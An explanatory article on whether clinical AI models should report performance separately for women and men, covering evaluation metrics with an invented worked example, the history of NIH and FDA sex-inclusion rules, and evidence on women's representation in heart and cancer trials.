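# Should medical AI models be evaluated and reported separately for women and men?

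## What does it mean to report a medical AI model's performance by sex?

A clinical AI model is software trained on data to diagnose, triage, predict or advise in health care. One model might look for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, while another might estimate a patient's risk of stroke from their records. Developers and researchers test these models on patients whose outcomes they know, and publish figures for how often the model was right. They can give those figures for all patients together, or separately for women and men. People disagree about whether developers and researchers should be required to give the separate figures.

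The case for an obligation borrows from clinical trials, in which researchers give patients a treatment and measure its effect. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stipulated that large late-stage trials should include women, so that researchers could validly compare a treatment's effect between the sexes (Heidari, Babor and colleagues, 2016, *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*). The same reasoning seems to apply to AI models. A trial yields an average over everyone enrolled, so a drug that helps men a great deal and women very little can still have a respectable average. A test of an AI model also yields an average, but doctors apply the model to one patient at a time.

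A trial has to recruit women before it starts, but most AI models face only retrospective validation, in which someone runs the model on existing patient data instead of enrolling patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) describe retrospective validation as the usual evidence behind AI devices on the US market. If the stored data include each patient's sex, producing separate figures for women and men takes little more than a second run of the same calculation.

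Advocates want that calculation done routinely. The World Economic Forum (2025) called on researchers to treat sex as a "first-order variable" and to validate their models separately for women and men. However, *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research* warns that the turn towards studying sex differences can do unintended harm by reinforcing the assumption that biology alone explains differences between women and men. This objection concerns how people interpret separate figures, so one can accept it and still want the figures published. But it also makes it important to know exactly what the figures measure.

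Sex is the classification of people as female or male by biological traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy, though most medical datasets use the sex entered in the patient's record. Gender is a person's identity and the social roles and expectations attached to being a woman or a man. Sex-disaggregated reporting means giving results separately for female and male patients, with the number of patients in each group.

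### The measures

Most clinical AI models produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score is often an estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease. Somebody has to choose the lowest score to act on, called the decision threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score is at or above it.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a patient with cancer.

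Two rates describe a model's performance at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If the model flags 80 of 100 patients with the condition, its sensitivity is 80% and it misses 20 cases. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. Many papers report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so a sensitivity figure is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

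AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that always ranks the sick patient higher has an AUROC of 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues show that if every probability from the ovarian model were divided by 100, the model would advise against extensive surgery even for a woman at extreme risk, but its AUROC would not change.

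Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. The crudest check divides the number of cases observed by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means it overestimates risk.

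### An invented example

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In each group 100 patients have the disease and 900 do not. The hospital uses one threshold for everybody, and the results are these:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With the disease | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 12 | 32 |
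| False alarms | 90 | 153 | 243 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% | 13.5% |
| AUROC | about 0.93 | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |

The last column shows that the model finds 84% of all cases and wrongly flags 13.5% of all healthy patients, but neither figure is accurate for women or men separately. The model misses more cases among women (20, versus 12 among men) and raises more false alarms among men (153, versus 90 among women).

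Splitting the AUROC by sex does not help, because the men's scores are higher whether or not they are sick. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the figures in the table are what we would see if every man scored about a third of a standard deviation above a comparable woman. The model would then separate sick from healthy patients equally well within each sex, so the AUROCs would match, but larger shares of both sick and healthy men than of comparable women would score above the shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They conclude that a model that ranks one group's patients less well needs to be improved, but if the groups differ only at the threshold, the hospital can move the threshold without retraining the model.

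The shift does affect comparisons between the sexes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a sick man scores higher than a healthy woman about 96 times in 100, but a sick woman scores higher than a healthy man only about 90 times in 100. The pooled AUROC averages these cross-sex pairs with the pairs within each sex and is again 0.93.

Checking calibration by sex would have revealed the problem. The disease is equally common in women and men, so if the scores are meant as probabilities and the men's are higher on average, the scores must be wrong for at least one sex. If the model predicts an average risk of 8% for women and 12% for men, when the true risk is 10% for both, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1.25 in women and 0.83 in men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall ratio is exactly 1, so the model appears well calibrated when the two groups are combined.

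Whether the model works worse for women or for men depends on the measure. Its sensitivity is 8 percentage points higher for men, but its false positive rate is 7 points lower for women. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is also higher for women, at 89% against 83.5% for men. Flagged women are more likely to have the disease than flagged men (47% versus 37%).

One way to decide which sex the model serves better is to weigh false alarms against missed cases, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. The model finds 8 more cases among the men than among the women and raises 63 more false alarms, or about 8 for each extra case. A doctor who would accept nine false alarms to find one more case should conclude that the model serves the men slightly better, while one who would accept only four should conclude that it serves the women better. The same trade-off applies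 to any fix. Raising the men's threshold until their rates match the women's would spare 63 healthy men a false alarm but leave 8 more sick men undetected.

### Three meanings of "by sex"

People who say that a model "was tested by sex" can mean quite different things. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for authors who publish prediction models, already contains these distinctions. It has one item for reporting the characteristics of the patients in the data and another for reporting the model's performance in key subgroups, and its glossary gives sex as an example of a predictor, meaning an input to the model.

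At its simplest, reporting by sex means stating how many women and how many men were in the data. The report should specify which data, because developers build a model on training data and should then test it on patients who were not in that set. *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research* treats the two sets separately because an unbalanced training set may produce a model that performs differently for women and men, while an unbalanced test set may lead evaluators to the wrong conclusion about whether it does.

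The number of women and men in a test set does not show how well a model performs for each. The invented test set had equal numbers of both, and there was still a gap in performance. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the lowest sensitivity a subgroup could have, given the pooled figure. The share of cases the model missed overall is divided by the subgroup's share of the patients (for sensitivity, the patients with the disease), and the result is subtracted from 1. Women make up half of the patients with the disease in the invented test set, so their lowest possible sensitivity is 1 − 0.16/0.5, or 68%. That would be the figure if all 32 missed cases were women, and it would be 100% if all were men. A reader who has only the pooled sensitivity and the head count therefore knows only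 that sensitivity in women is between 68% and 100%. The range is wider for smaller subgroups.

Advocates of separate reporting usually mean reporting the model's performance as measured in each sex. A performance gap by sex is a difference between female and male patients in a stated measure. The measure must be stated because the invented model has a gap in sensitivity but practically none in AUROC. The report should also give the number of patients in each group. For sensitivity, the relevant number is how many patients have the disease. If the model finds 80 of 100 cases in women, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is about 71% to 87%, however many healthy women the test included.

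A gap in performance between women and men also doesn't prove by itself that a model is bad or unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show mathematically that even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in two groups if the disease is more common in one group or presents differently in it.

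The remaining meaning concerns whether the model takes the patient's sex as an input. Pfohl and colleagues call a model that does so "subgroup-aware" and one that does not "subgroup-agnostic". Developers can also fit a separate model for each sex. These approaches can improve the predictions only if sex carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack. In the invented example it does, because the same score means a higher risk in a woman than in a man, and a model given the patient's sex could learn to correct for that.

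Whether a model should use sex as an input can change with the evidence. CHA2DS2-VASc, a points score that estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), uses sex as an input. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* that a wrongly recorded sex could therefore affect whether a patient gets blood thinners. The score's designers counted female sex as a risk factor because older data showed more strokes among women with the condition. That difference has since narrowed, according to *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*, and in 2024 the European Society of Cardiology favoured a version without sex. To measure how well either version predicts strokes in women and in men, researchers need to know the sex of the patients in the test data, even if the score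 doesn't use it.

A model may also use sex even when sex is not one of its inputs. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that sex can be recovered from the numerical features that chest X-ray models extract from an image. A model's list of inputs does not show whether it uses that information to detect disease.

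## What do the sex-reporting rules in medical research require, and where did they come from?

The US has three sets of rules on studying and reporting sex in medical research, and people often confuse them. The NIH inclusion policy, which carries out a 1993 Act of Congress, covers NIH-funded research on people. The NIH's "sex as a biological variable" (SABV) policy covers anyone who applies for an NIH grant to study people or vertebrate animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the US, has separate regulations and recommendations for those companies.

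### From exclusion to inclusion

In 1977 the FDA advised drug companies to keep women of childbearing potential out of the earliest trials, in which researchers look for a safe dose. The agency was reacting to two disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness around 1960, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen meant to prevent miscarriage, was found to cause a rare cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. The advice covered any premenopausal woman able to become pregnant, even if she used contraception or her husband had had a vasectomy, but made an exception for life-threatening diseases. Women could still join later trials, but by then the company had usually chosen a dose by studying men.

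The NIH funds research but does not approve drugs, so it had to address the inclusion of women through its grants. In 1986 it adopted a policy that encouraged applicants to include women. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the policy had achieved little. The NIH had waited until 1989 to publish guidance on applying the policy, its staff applied it inconsistently, and the agency kept no data showing whether more women were taking part. Also in 1990, the NIH's acting director, William Raub, set up an Office of Research on Women's Health. The office's *About ORWH* attributes its founding to pressure from Congress, scientists and campaigners.

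Congress then made the policy law in the NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993, which the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994) reprints. The Act required the NIH's director to ensure that every clinical research project included women. If a clinical trial included them, its design had to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affected them differently. The Act also addressed the weak enforcement of the 1980s. Starting in fiscal year 1995, the director could not approve a proposal that didn't specify how it would comply, and reviewers had to count compliance as part of scientific merit.

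The FDA reversed its own advice a month later, in a guideline dated 22 July 1993. The change followed growing concern that companies were learning too little about how drugs affected women. The FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) also mentions a consensus by then that women should be allowed to decide for themselves whether to take part in trials.

### Whom the NIH inclusion policy binds

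The 1993 Act binds the director of the NIH, who passes the duty on to researchers through guidelines and the terms of each grant. The NIH published its first guidelines in March 1994. In October 2001, it added guidance on analysing and reporting results by sex in Phase 3 trials, the large late trials that test whether a treatment works well enough to use (White, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2021, *The Integration of Sex and Gender Considerations Into Biomedical Research*). Congress amended the law in December 2016, and the NIH's *Amendment* (2017) carried out the change by requiring researchers to submit some results by sex to ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public register of trials. The NIH issued the current version, *Revision* (NOT-OD-25-131), on 17 July 2025, and it took effect 30 days later.

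The NIH requires the clinical research it funds to include women, and it defines clinical research broadly to include epidemiology and health services research. To exclude women, a researcher must convince the director of the relevant NIH institute that including them would be inappropriate for the participants' health or for the purpose of the research.

The duty to compare women with men is much narrower. The Act applies it to "any clinical trial", but the NIH defines that term here as a broadly based, prospective Phase 3 study, usually with several hundred participants or more, that tests a new intervention against a control or compares existing treatments. Investigators in smaller trials must normally enrol women, but the policy does not require them to analyse the women's results separately.

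This definition covers interventions for diagnosis as well as treatment, so a large NIH-funded trial comparing AI-assisted diagnosis with ordinary care would apparently have to meet the same standard as a drug trial. Retrospective validation would not, because the researchers do not try out an intervention on anyone. So the NIH could pay to develop a model and test it retrospectively without this policy requiring anyone to compare its performance in women and men.

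### The three situations

The requirements for a Phase 3 trial depend on what earlier research has found. Before the trial begins, the investigators must review evidence such as animal studies, earlier clinical observations and studies of how the body processes the drug, looking for a "significant difference" between the sexes in the effect of the treatment. The NIH uses this phrase to mean a difference that matters to patients or to public health, so a statistically significant difference can be too small to count.

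If earlier studies strongly support such a difference, the investigators must design the trial to answer two primary questions, one about males and one about females, with enough participants to answer each.

If earlier studies strongly suggest that there is no important difference between the sexes, investigators don't have to use sex as a criterion for selecting participants. The NIH still strongly encourages, but doesn't require, them to include both sexes and analyse the results for each.

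Often the evidence will not be strong in either direction, especially for a new treatment. In that case the trial must include enough women for a valid analysis of the treatment's effects, and the investigators must describe the planned analysis in advance. However, the NIH does not require high statistical power for comparing women and men, meaning a high chance of detecting a difference if one exists. How much the policy achieves in these cases therefore depends on what counts as a valid analysis.

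### What counts as a valid analysis

The NIH defines a valid analysis as an unbiased assessment, one that "will, on average, yield the correct estimate" of the difference between two groups. The main requirements are that investigators assign participants of both sexes to the treatment and control groups by an unbiased process such as randomisation, judge the outcomes without bias, and use unbiased statistical methods to estimate and compare the effects. A small study can meet these requirements, because the estimate only has to be right on average over many repetitions of the trial. A single estimate can still be far from the truth.

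Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men take part in a trial, and half of each sex get a new drug. Among those who don't get it, 20% of each sex have a heart attack. Among those who do, 12% of the men and 18% of the women have one. The drug has cut the rate by 8 percentage points in men and only 2 in women, an average of 5.

The 95% confidence interval for the average benefit runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 points, so the investigators can be fairly sure that the drug works. The gap between the sexes is 6 points, which is larger than the average benefit, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 12.6, so they can't rule out that the drug works equally well in women and men. If the true gap were 6 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant difference only about 43% of the time. The analysis would still be valid under the NIH's definition.

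A trial with equal numbers of women and men measures the difference in benefit between the sexes less precisely than the average benefit, because each sex has only half the participants and the uncertainty in both groups affects the comparison. The margin of error for the difference is twice as wide as the margin for the average. Since margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants, measuring the difference as precisely as a 2,000-person trial measures the average would require 8,000 people.

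Under the Act, researchers can't leave women out of a clinical trial because including them would be expensive. In other clinical research, they can cite cost as a reason only if someone is already obtaining data of comparable quality by other means. These rules are less strict than they sound, because replacing some of the men in a trial with women need not make the trial bigger. The large expense comes from enrolling thousands of extra people to measure a difference between the sexes precisely, and the NIH doesn't ask for that unless earlier evidence strongly suggests a difference.

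### Reporting and enforcement

The NIH monitors compliance from the application to the end of the grant. Peer reviewers evaluate the plans for including women and, in Phase 3 trials, for the valid analysis. After the award, investigators whose Phase 3 trials require the analysis must report their enrollment numbers and their progress on the analysis every year. If they have not finished the analysis when the grant ends, they must explain why and submit a plan for completing it.

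The duty to make the results public applies only to Phase 3 trials that are also "applicable clinical trials", which generally means trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the FDA regulates. It would not normally cover an NIH-funded Phase 3 trial of a talking therapy. Investigators must register an applicable trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and name the outcomes they will report by sex. They generally have a year from the primary completion date to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but the NIH allowed for delays of up to two more years if the FDA had not yet approved the product or the use under study.

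Researchers have more freedom in what they publish in journals. The NIH strongly encourages them to include the analysis by sex in every paper they submit, but if they find no difference, a brief statement saying so is enough. A doctor who reads only the journal article may therefore not see the figures for women.

The penalty for failing to post results is also mild. As amended in 2016, the U.S. Code's section *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research* directs the NIH director to consider, "as appropriate", whether an institution has complied before awarding it another grant. This leaves much to the director's discretion. The amendment also requires the advisory councils of the NIH's institutes to report every three years how many completed studies have submitted their results by sex, so Congress can find out how often researchers comply.

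### Sex as a biological variable

By the 2010s women made up roughly half of the participants in NIH-supported clinical research, but scientists still did most of their laboratory work on male animals and cells. Many avoided female animals because they expected hormonal cycles to make results more variable. Undark's *The Future of Sex as a Biological Variable in Health Research* cites a 2016 study of more than 50 strains of rats that found males were generally more variable than females.

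In May 2014, the NIH announced that it would require the researchers it funded to consider both sexes in preclinical research, which comes before trials in people. Francis Collins, then its director, and Janine Clayton, the head of its women's health office, made the announcement in *Nature* and argued that relying on males hid differences that could guide clinical studies. That October, Clayton's office, which called sex a "blind spot in biomedical research," held a workshop on how to include it as a factor in studies (NIH Office of Research on Women's Health, 2015).

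The NIH (2015) set out the formal SABV policy in a notice, and reviewers began applying it to applications due on or after 25 January 2016. The policy is broader than the 2014 announcement because it covers studies of humans as well as vertebrate animals. The NIH expects applicants to factor sex into the design, analysis and reporting of their research, and they must give a strong justification for studying only one sex. Unlike the inclusion policy, SABV does not rest on a statute that specifies a comparison between women and men.

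The NIH policy also does not require every experiment to be large enough to detect a sex difference. The agency's *Questions & Answers* on the policy advised that researchers might need larger samples if earlier evidence suggested that sex influenced what they were studying. It also said that costs might rise.

The NIH enforces the rules mostly when it decides whom to fund. According to White and colleagues, reviewers consider how an applicant has dealt with sex when they score the proposed methods, so an applicant who answers poorly can lose the grant. The pressure to follow through is weaker once the grant is awarded. This may be one reason why most of the recent studies analyzed in Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex* did not report their findings separately by sex.

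### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

A company that pays for its own drug trial doesn't have to follow either NIH policy, but it does have to satisfy the FDA. The FDA's regulations have legal force, but its guidance documents use "should" for recommendations that companies are free to decline. The FDA's draft guidance *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025) lists the regulations that apply.

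The Demographic Rule, a 1998 regulation, requires a company testing a new drug to report each year how many people it has enrolled, by sex, age group and race. When the company applies for approval, it must present the evidence on safety and effectiveness by sex and identify any dose changes that particular groups need. Labels for the sleeping pill zolpidem, for example, recommend a lower starting dose for women, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly.

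A regulation from 2000 allows the FDA to halt a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease if the company excludes women or men because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. The regulation has three exceptions.

These regulations set no minimum number of women. The Demographic Rule's requirements for approval applications do not cover medical devices, which legally include much diagnostic AI software. In 2022 Congress required sponsors of certain drug and device trials to submit enrolment goals by sex. But this requirement applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance on the subject, and that guidance was still a draft in January 2025.

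*Study of Sex Differences* would replace the FDA's guideline of July 1993. The agency announced the draft in the Federal Register (2025) on 7 January 2025 and asked for comments by 7 April. The FDA recommended that companies enrol women and men in proportions that reflect who has the disease, and enrol more of either sex if there is a plausible biological reason to expect a different response. It also recommended that they estimate the difference in effect between the sexes and give a confidence interval, but warned that most trials are too small to test reliably for such a difference, as in the invented heart-attack trial.

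### What changed after January 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, under which the US government recognises only two sexes. The order directs federal agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" and to remove wording that promotes what it calls gender ideology.

Within days, the NIH's page on the SABV policy showed only the words "Access denied", Undark reported. The agency later restored a short summary. In February, several pages about the policy were labeled "Historic document published prior to January 20, 2025", López Lloreda (2025) reported in *NIH appears to archive policy requiring female animals in studies*. Two days after that article came out, the label was gone from the main policy page but remained on the guidance document.

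The fullest explanation comes from one anonymous social scientist in the NIH director's office, who told Undark that the pages were removed because the word "gender" appeared throughout them, and that the women's health office had removed more than the order required. More than a year later, about 800 pages were still missing from the office's website. The office did not respond to Undark's questions.

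Researchers were confused because they were supposed to explain in their applications how they would account for female animals, while NIH officials were searching grants for flagged words that included "female" and "women", according to López Lloreda. Rebecca Shansky, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Undark that scientists who had followed the policy for a decade now wondered whether doing so would hurt their chances of funding. Others welcomed the order. Aaron Kheriaty, a psychiatrist at the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, conceded that it might have eliminated some worthwhile research, but argued that treating gender as a social construct had confused biomedical science and that a cleanup was overdue.

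The NIH's July 2025 revision left most of the inclusion policy unchanged. It replaced "sex/gender" with "sex", gave the policy a new title and updated the racial and ethnic categories. An older regulation requires peer reviewers to check that a study includes "both genders", which the NIH now interprets as both sexes. The definition of valid analysis is almost word for word the one the NIH used in 2017.

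SABV also still appears to be in force in late 2026. In June 2026 the 2015 notice was still on the NIH's grants website, with no sign that the agency had withdrawn it. A government database of health information still contained the NIH policy text in a record updated on 24 July, and in October the NIH Office of Research on Women's Health listed the policy in its website's menu. These pages don't show how strictly reviewers apply it. The anonymous official told Undark that the requirement to study both sexes stood, but that applicants who wanted to examine social influences on health would not get funding.

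The FDA made a similar edit to its draft guidance, which it reissued in December 2025 without a formal announcement. According to *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (Eglovitch, 2026), the new version has no definition of gender, no mention of intersex traits and no section on data standards, but keeps the advice on enrolling women and estimating effects in each sex. In a joint statement with an Alzheimer's coalition, the Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR, 2026) complained that the FDA seemed to have made the changes mainly to delete gender terms, with little sign that it had used the public's comments. In March 2026, the FDA's page for the new version still classed it as a draft, "Not for implementation".

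### Other countries and the journals

Like SABV, the rules of research funders in Canada and the European Union apply to grant applicants, but they cover gender as well as sex. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research began including both in its applications in 2006. Its reviewers must now rate an applicant's handling of sex and gender as a strength, a weakness or not applicable, and give written feedback. Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that began in 2021, requires an analysis of sex and gender in every proposal unless the applicants can justify leaving it out.

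White and colleagues concluded from the European experience that researchers easily ignore the subject unless funders insist on it. Several of these authors, including Clayton, worked for the agencies they describe, so their paper is a better guide to what the rules require than to how well those rules work.

European drug regulators are also moving towards reporting by sex. The European Medicines Agency's *Women are missing from medicines development* (2026) proposed ten priorities on 30 September. They include more women in trials and data broken down by sex, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa pide más mujeres en los ensayos clínicos* (2026). In November the UK's medicines regulator published a women's health programme for 2026 to 2030 (MHRA, 2026).

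The NIH only encourages researchers to report results by sex in their publications, but journals can require it. In 2016, a committee of the European Association of Science Editors published the Sex and Gender Equity in Research (SAGER) guidelines for authors and editors. The guidelines ask authors to name the sex in the title and abstract if a study included only one, to explain in the methods how they took sex and gender into account, and to present data by sex where appropriate. They also ask authors who analyse their results by sex to report what they find whether or not there is a difference. SAGER is not binding on its own, so its effect depends on whether journals adopt it and editors enforce it.

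In the UK, the Medical Science Sex and Gender Equity (MESSAGE) project has written a model policy for research funders, set out in the George Institute for Global Health's *Accounting for sex and gender in biomedical, health and care research* (2024). Applicants to a funder that adopts the policy should study a representative sample and plan an analysis by sex or gender, or explain why they will not. Like the NIH's policy, it does not require every study to be large enough to detect a difference. But researchers should always publish summary statistics by sex or gender, even if they ran no statistical comparison.

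MESSAGE is stricter than the NIH about leaving out one sex. Evidence that sex makes no difference exempts a Phase 3 trial from the NIH's requirement on selecting participants, but under MESSAGE it is usually not a good enough reason to exclude one sex. MESSAGE is more lenient about cost, which a funder may weigh against a study's scientific quality.

The framework also covers researchers who use existing data, as most people who test medical AI models do. These researchers should report how many people of each sex or gender the original dataset contains and compare that with the population they want to learn about. If an old database has no record of sex, The George Institute for Global Health accepts this as a possible justification for not accounting for sex. Proposals for new databases must meet the policy in full.

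## Were women under-represented in trials, and did the rules change that?

Many diseases are more common in one sex, so counting the women in a trial is not enough to show whether it had too few. Researchers therefore use the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which is women's share of a trial's participants divided by their share of the people who have the disease. A ratio of 1 means that women take part in proportion to their numbers among patients. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 counts as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. For example, if women make up 35% of the participants in a trial on coronary heart disease and 43% of the people with the disease, the ratio is 0.35/0.43, or 0.81, which is just above the threshold for under-representation.

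The same trial would fail under another formula in use. In *A comprehensive analysis of female participation in cardiovascular trials*, van der Bijl, Roeters van Lennep and colleagues (2025) divide the ratio of women to men in the trial by the ratio of women to men among patients. They use the same cut-off of 0.8, but the trial now scores (35/65)/(43/57), or 0.71.

### Heart trials and cancer trials

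Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, collected 1,079 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov on heart disease and related conditions. Women made up 41% of the roughly 1.4 million participants. The ratio varied widely by disease:

| Condition | Women's share of US patients | Median ratio in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 65% | 0.59 |
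| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 0.66 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 34% | 0.71 |
| Stroke | 57% | 0.74 |
| Heart failure | 45% | 0.80 |
| High blood pressure | 49% | 0.82 |
| Abnormal blood fats | 55% | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 44% | 0.90 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 57% | 1.30 |
| Obesity | 51% | 1.44 |

Trials on acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina) had the smallest share of women, at 22% of participants. Women were 42% of participants in trials on irregular heart rhythms, but atrial fibrillation has a lower ratio because Rivera and colleagues took women to be 65% of atrial fibrillation patients. If women were only half of those patients, the ratio would be 0.83, which counts as adequate. *Women's heart disease research in the Netherlands* cites an analysis of trials behind FDA drug approvals from 2005 to 2015 in which the ratio for atrial fibrillation was adequate. Rivera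 and colleagues acknowledge that their figures on who has each disease come from sources of uneven quality.

Cancer trials had almost the same share of women but a better ratio. Kalathoor, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of women in clinical trials supporting FDA-approval of contemporary cancer therapies*, examined 148 trials behind the approval of 99 drugs between 1998 and 2018, leaving out trials specific to one sex. Women were 40.7% of the participants, and the average ratio was 0.91, measured against new cases of each cancer rather than everyone living with it. The ratio was lowest for cancers of the stomach (0.63), liver (0.71) and lung (0.81). Kalathoor and colleagues count women as under-represented in two-thirds of the trials and name lung cancer among the worst, although 0.81 would pass the usual cut-off.

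Women are under-represented in trials for coronary heart disease and stomach cancer but not obesity, and the evidence for atrial fibrillation is debatable. The reasons are also uncertain. Rivera and colleagues point to exclusions related to pregnancy and to upper age limits, which exclude more women because women tend to develop heart disease later than men. But in *Sex differences in pharmacological treatment of heart failure*, van der Bijl, Scholte and colleagues (2026) checked the entry criteria of 139 drug trials and found an upper age limit in only about eight. Most trials don't publish how many women and men they approached, so Rivera and colleagues could not tell whether doctors invited fewer women or more women declined.

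### Did participation rise?

The effect of the 1993 Act is hard to measure because the NIH had kept no baseline data. The NIH reported that by 2015 women made up roughly half of the participants in the Phase 3 trials it funded, but that figure combines all diseases. Women could still have been under-represented in heart trials if other trials enrolled mostly women.

Women's participation in heart and cancer trials overall has barely changed. Rivera and colleagues found no significant overall trend in the ratio from 2017 to 2023, though heart failure trials improved. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* found that women made up 38.5% of participants across 1,593 trials, with only a very small rise between 2018 and 2024. *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials* covers 148 heart trials. The share with a ratio of at least 0.8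 fell from 50% for trials published between 1992 and 2008 to 32% for those published between 2019 and 2022, but the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. Kalathoor and colleagues found no change in cancer trials over two decades.

These flat trends are weak evidence against the NIH policy, because it doesn't apply to most of the trials. Companies were the sole sponsors of 40% of the trials that Rivera and colleagues collected, and the FDA doesn't require companies to enroll a minimum number of women. Government agencies were the sole sponsors of under 5%. Women made up only 6.6% of participants in those trials, but the category includes the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly men.

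Trials in the US had a median ratio of 1.05, against 0.71 in Europe. The review did not adjust for which diseases the trials studied, so the difference may have nothing to do with US regulation.

### Were the results analysed by sex?

Enrolling women makes it possible to compare the sexes, but researchers still have to make the comparison. The Northwestern University study published in April 2026 measured how often they did so under the SABV policy. It used a random sample of 1,000 from the 7,671 projects that the NIH had funded in 2017 and 2018 through R01 grants, the agency's main grants for independent research. *Dataset for Incorporation of the NIH Sex as a Biological Variable Policy* (2025) explains that screening these projects and looking for the latest publication from each left 574 suitable articles.

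*Much Progress Needed Planning Research to Consider Sex as a Biological Variable* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that, of the 574 articles, 350 included both sexes, 290 gave the number of each, and 155 analysed the data by sex. Those 155 are 44% of the 350 that could have compared the sexes and 27% of all the articles.

Northwestern University's press release describes the 350 articles (61%) as those that "consider sex as a biological variable". This is misleading because a study can include both sexes but ignore differences between them, and a study of prostate cancer can leave women out and still comply with the policy. Only 24 articles explained how they had handled sex, and a few of those still gave hormonal variability as a reason for excluding females.

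The study is a limited measure of compliance. It covers both animal and human research, and researchers were less likely to include and report both sexes in animal studies. It also includes only one article per grant, so some teams may have published an analysis by sex elsewhere.

Reviews limited to clinical trials have not found much better practice. Zucker and Prendergast (2020), in *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women*, cite a 2018 review of 107 NIH-funded randomised trials that had enrolled both sexes. Only 26% reported at least one outcome by sex or accounted for sex in the statistics. Summaries of trials also often leave out results by sex. *Lack of sex-related analysis and reporting in Cochrane Reviews* reports that, of 516 reviews the Cochrane Collaboration published in 2018, 380 described the participants by sex, but only 142 gave main outcomes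 or subgroup results by sex. Side effects are reported by sex least often. Nearly all the cancer trials that Kalathoor and colleagues examined reported how many women took part, but only 4% reported safety by sex.

### Zolpidem and adverse reactions

The best-known case for comparing the sexes is the sleeping pill zolpidem, which the FDA approved in 1992 at the same dose for everyone. In January 2013 the agency told manufacturers to lower the recommended starting dose for women from 10 mg to 5 mg, and to suggest that doctors consider 5 mg for men. Studies had indicated that blood levels above about 50 nanograms per millilitre could impair driving. In studies of how the body processes the drug, about 250 women and 250 men had taken 10 mg. Eight hours later, 15% of the women and 3% of the men were still above that level, according to the FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia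 drugs* (2013).

Critics dispute whether the dose should depend on sex. *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research* argues that women and men do not differ significantly in how fast they clear zolpidem after adjusting for body weight, and that the FDA's advice leaves many women undertreated. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a Korean study, cites a reanalysis in which body weight did not explain women's slower clearance. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a difference can lose statistical significance without disappearing. But the reanalysis also found no difference between women and men in how well the drug worked or in adverse reactions. The Korean researchers knew of no other country that had lowered the starting dose for women.

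Sex only roughly predicts who is at risk. In the FDA's data, 85% of women on the old dose were below the worrying level.

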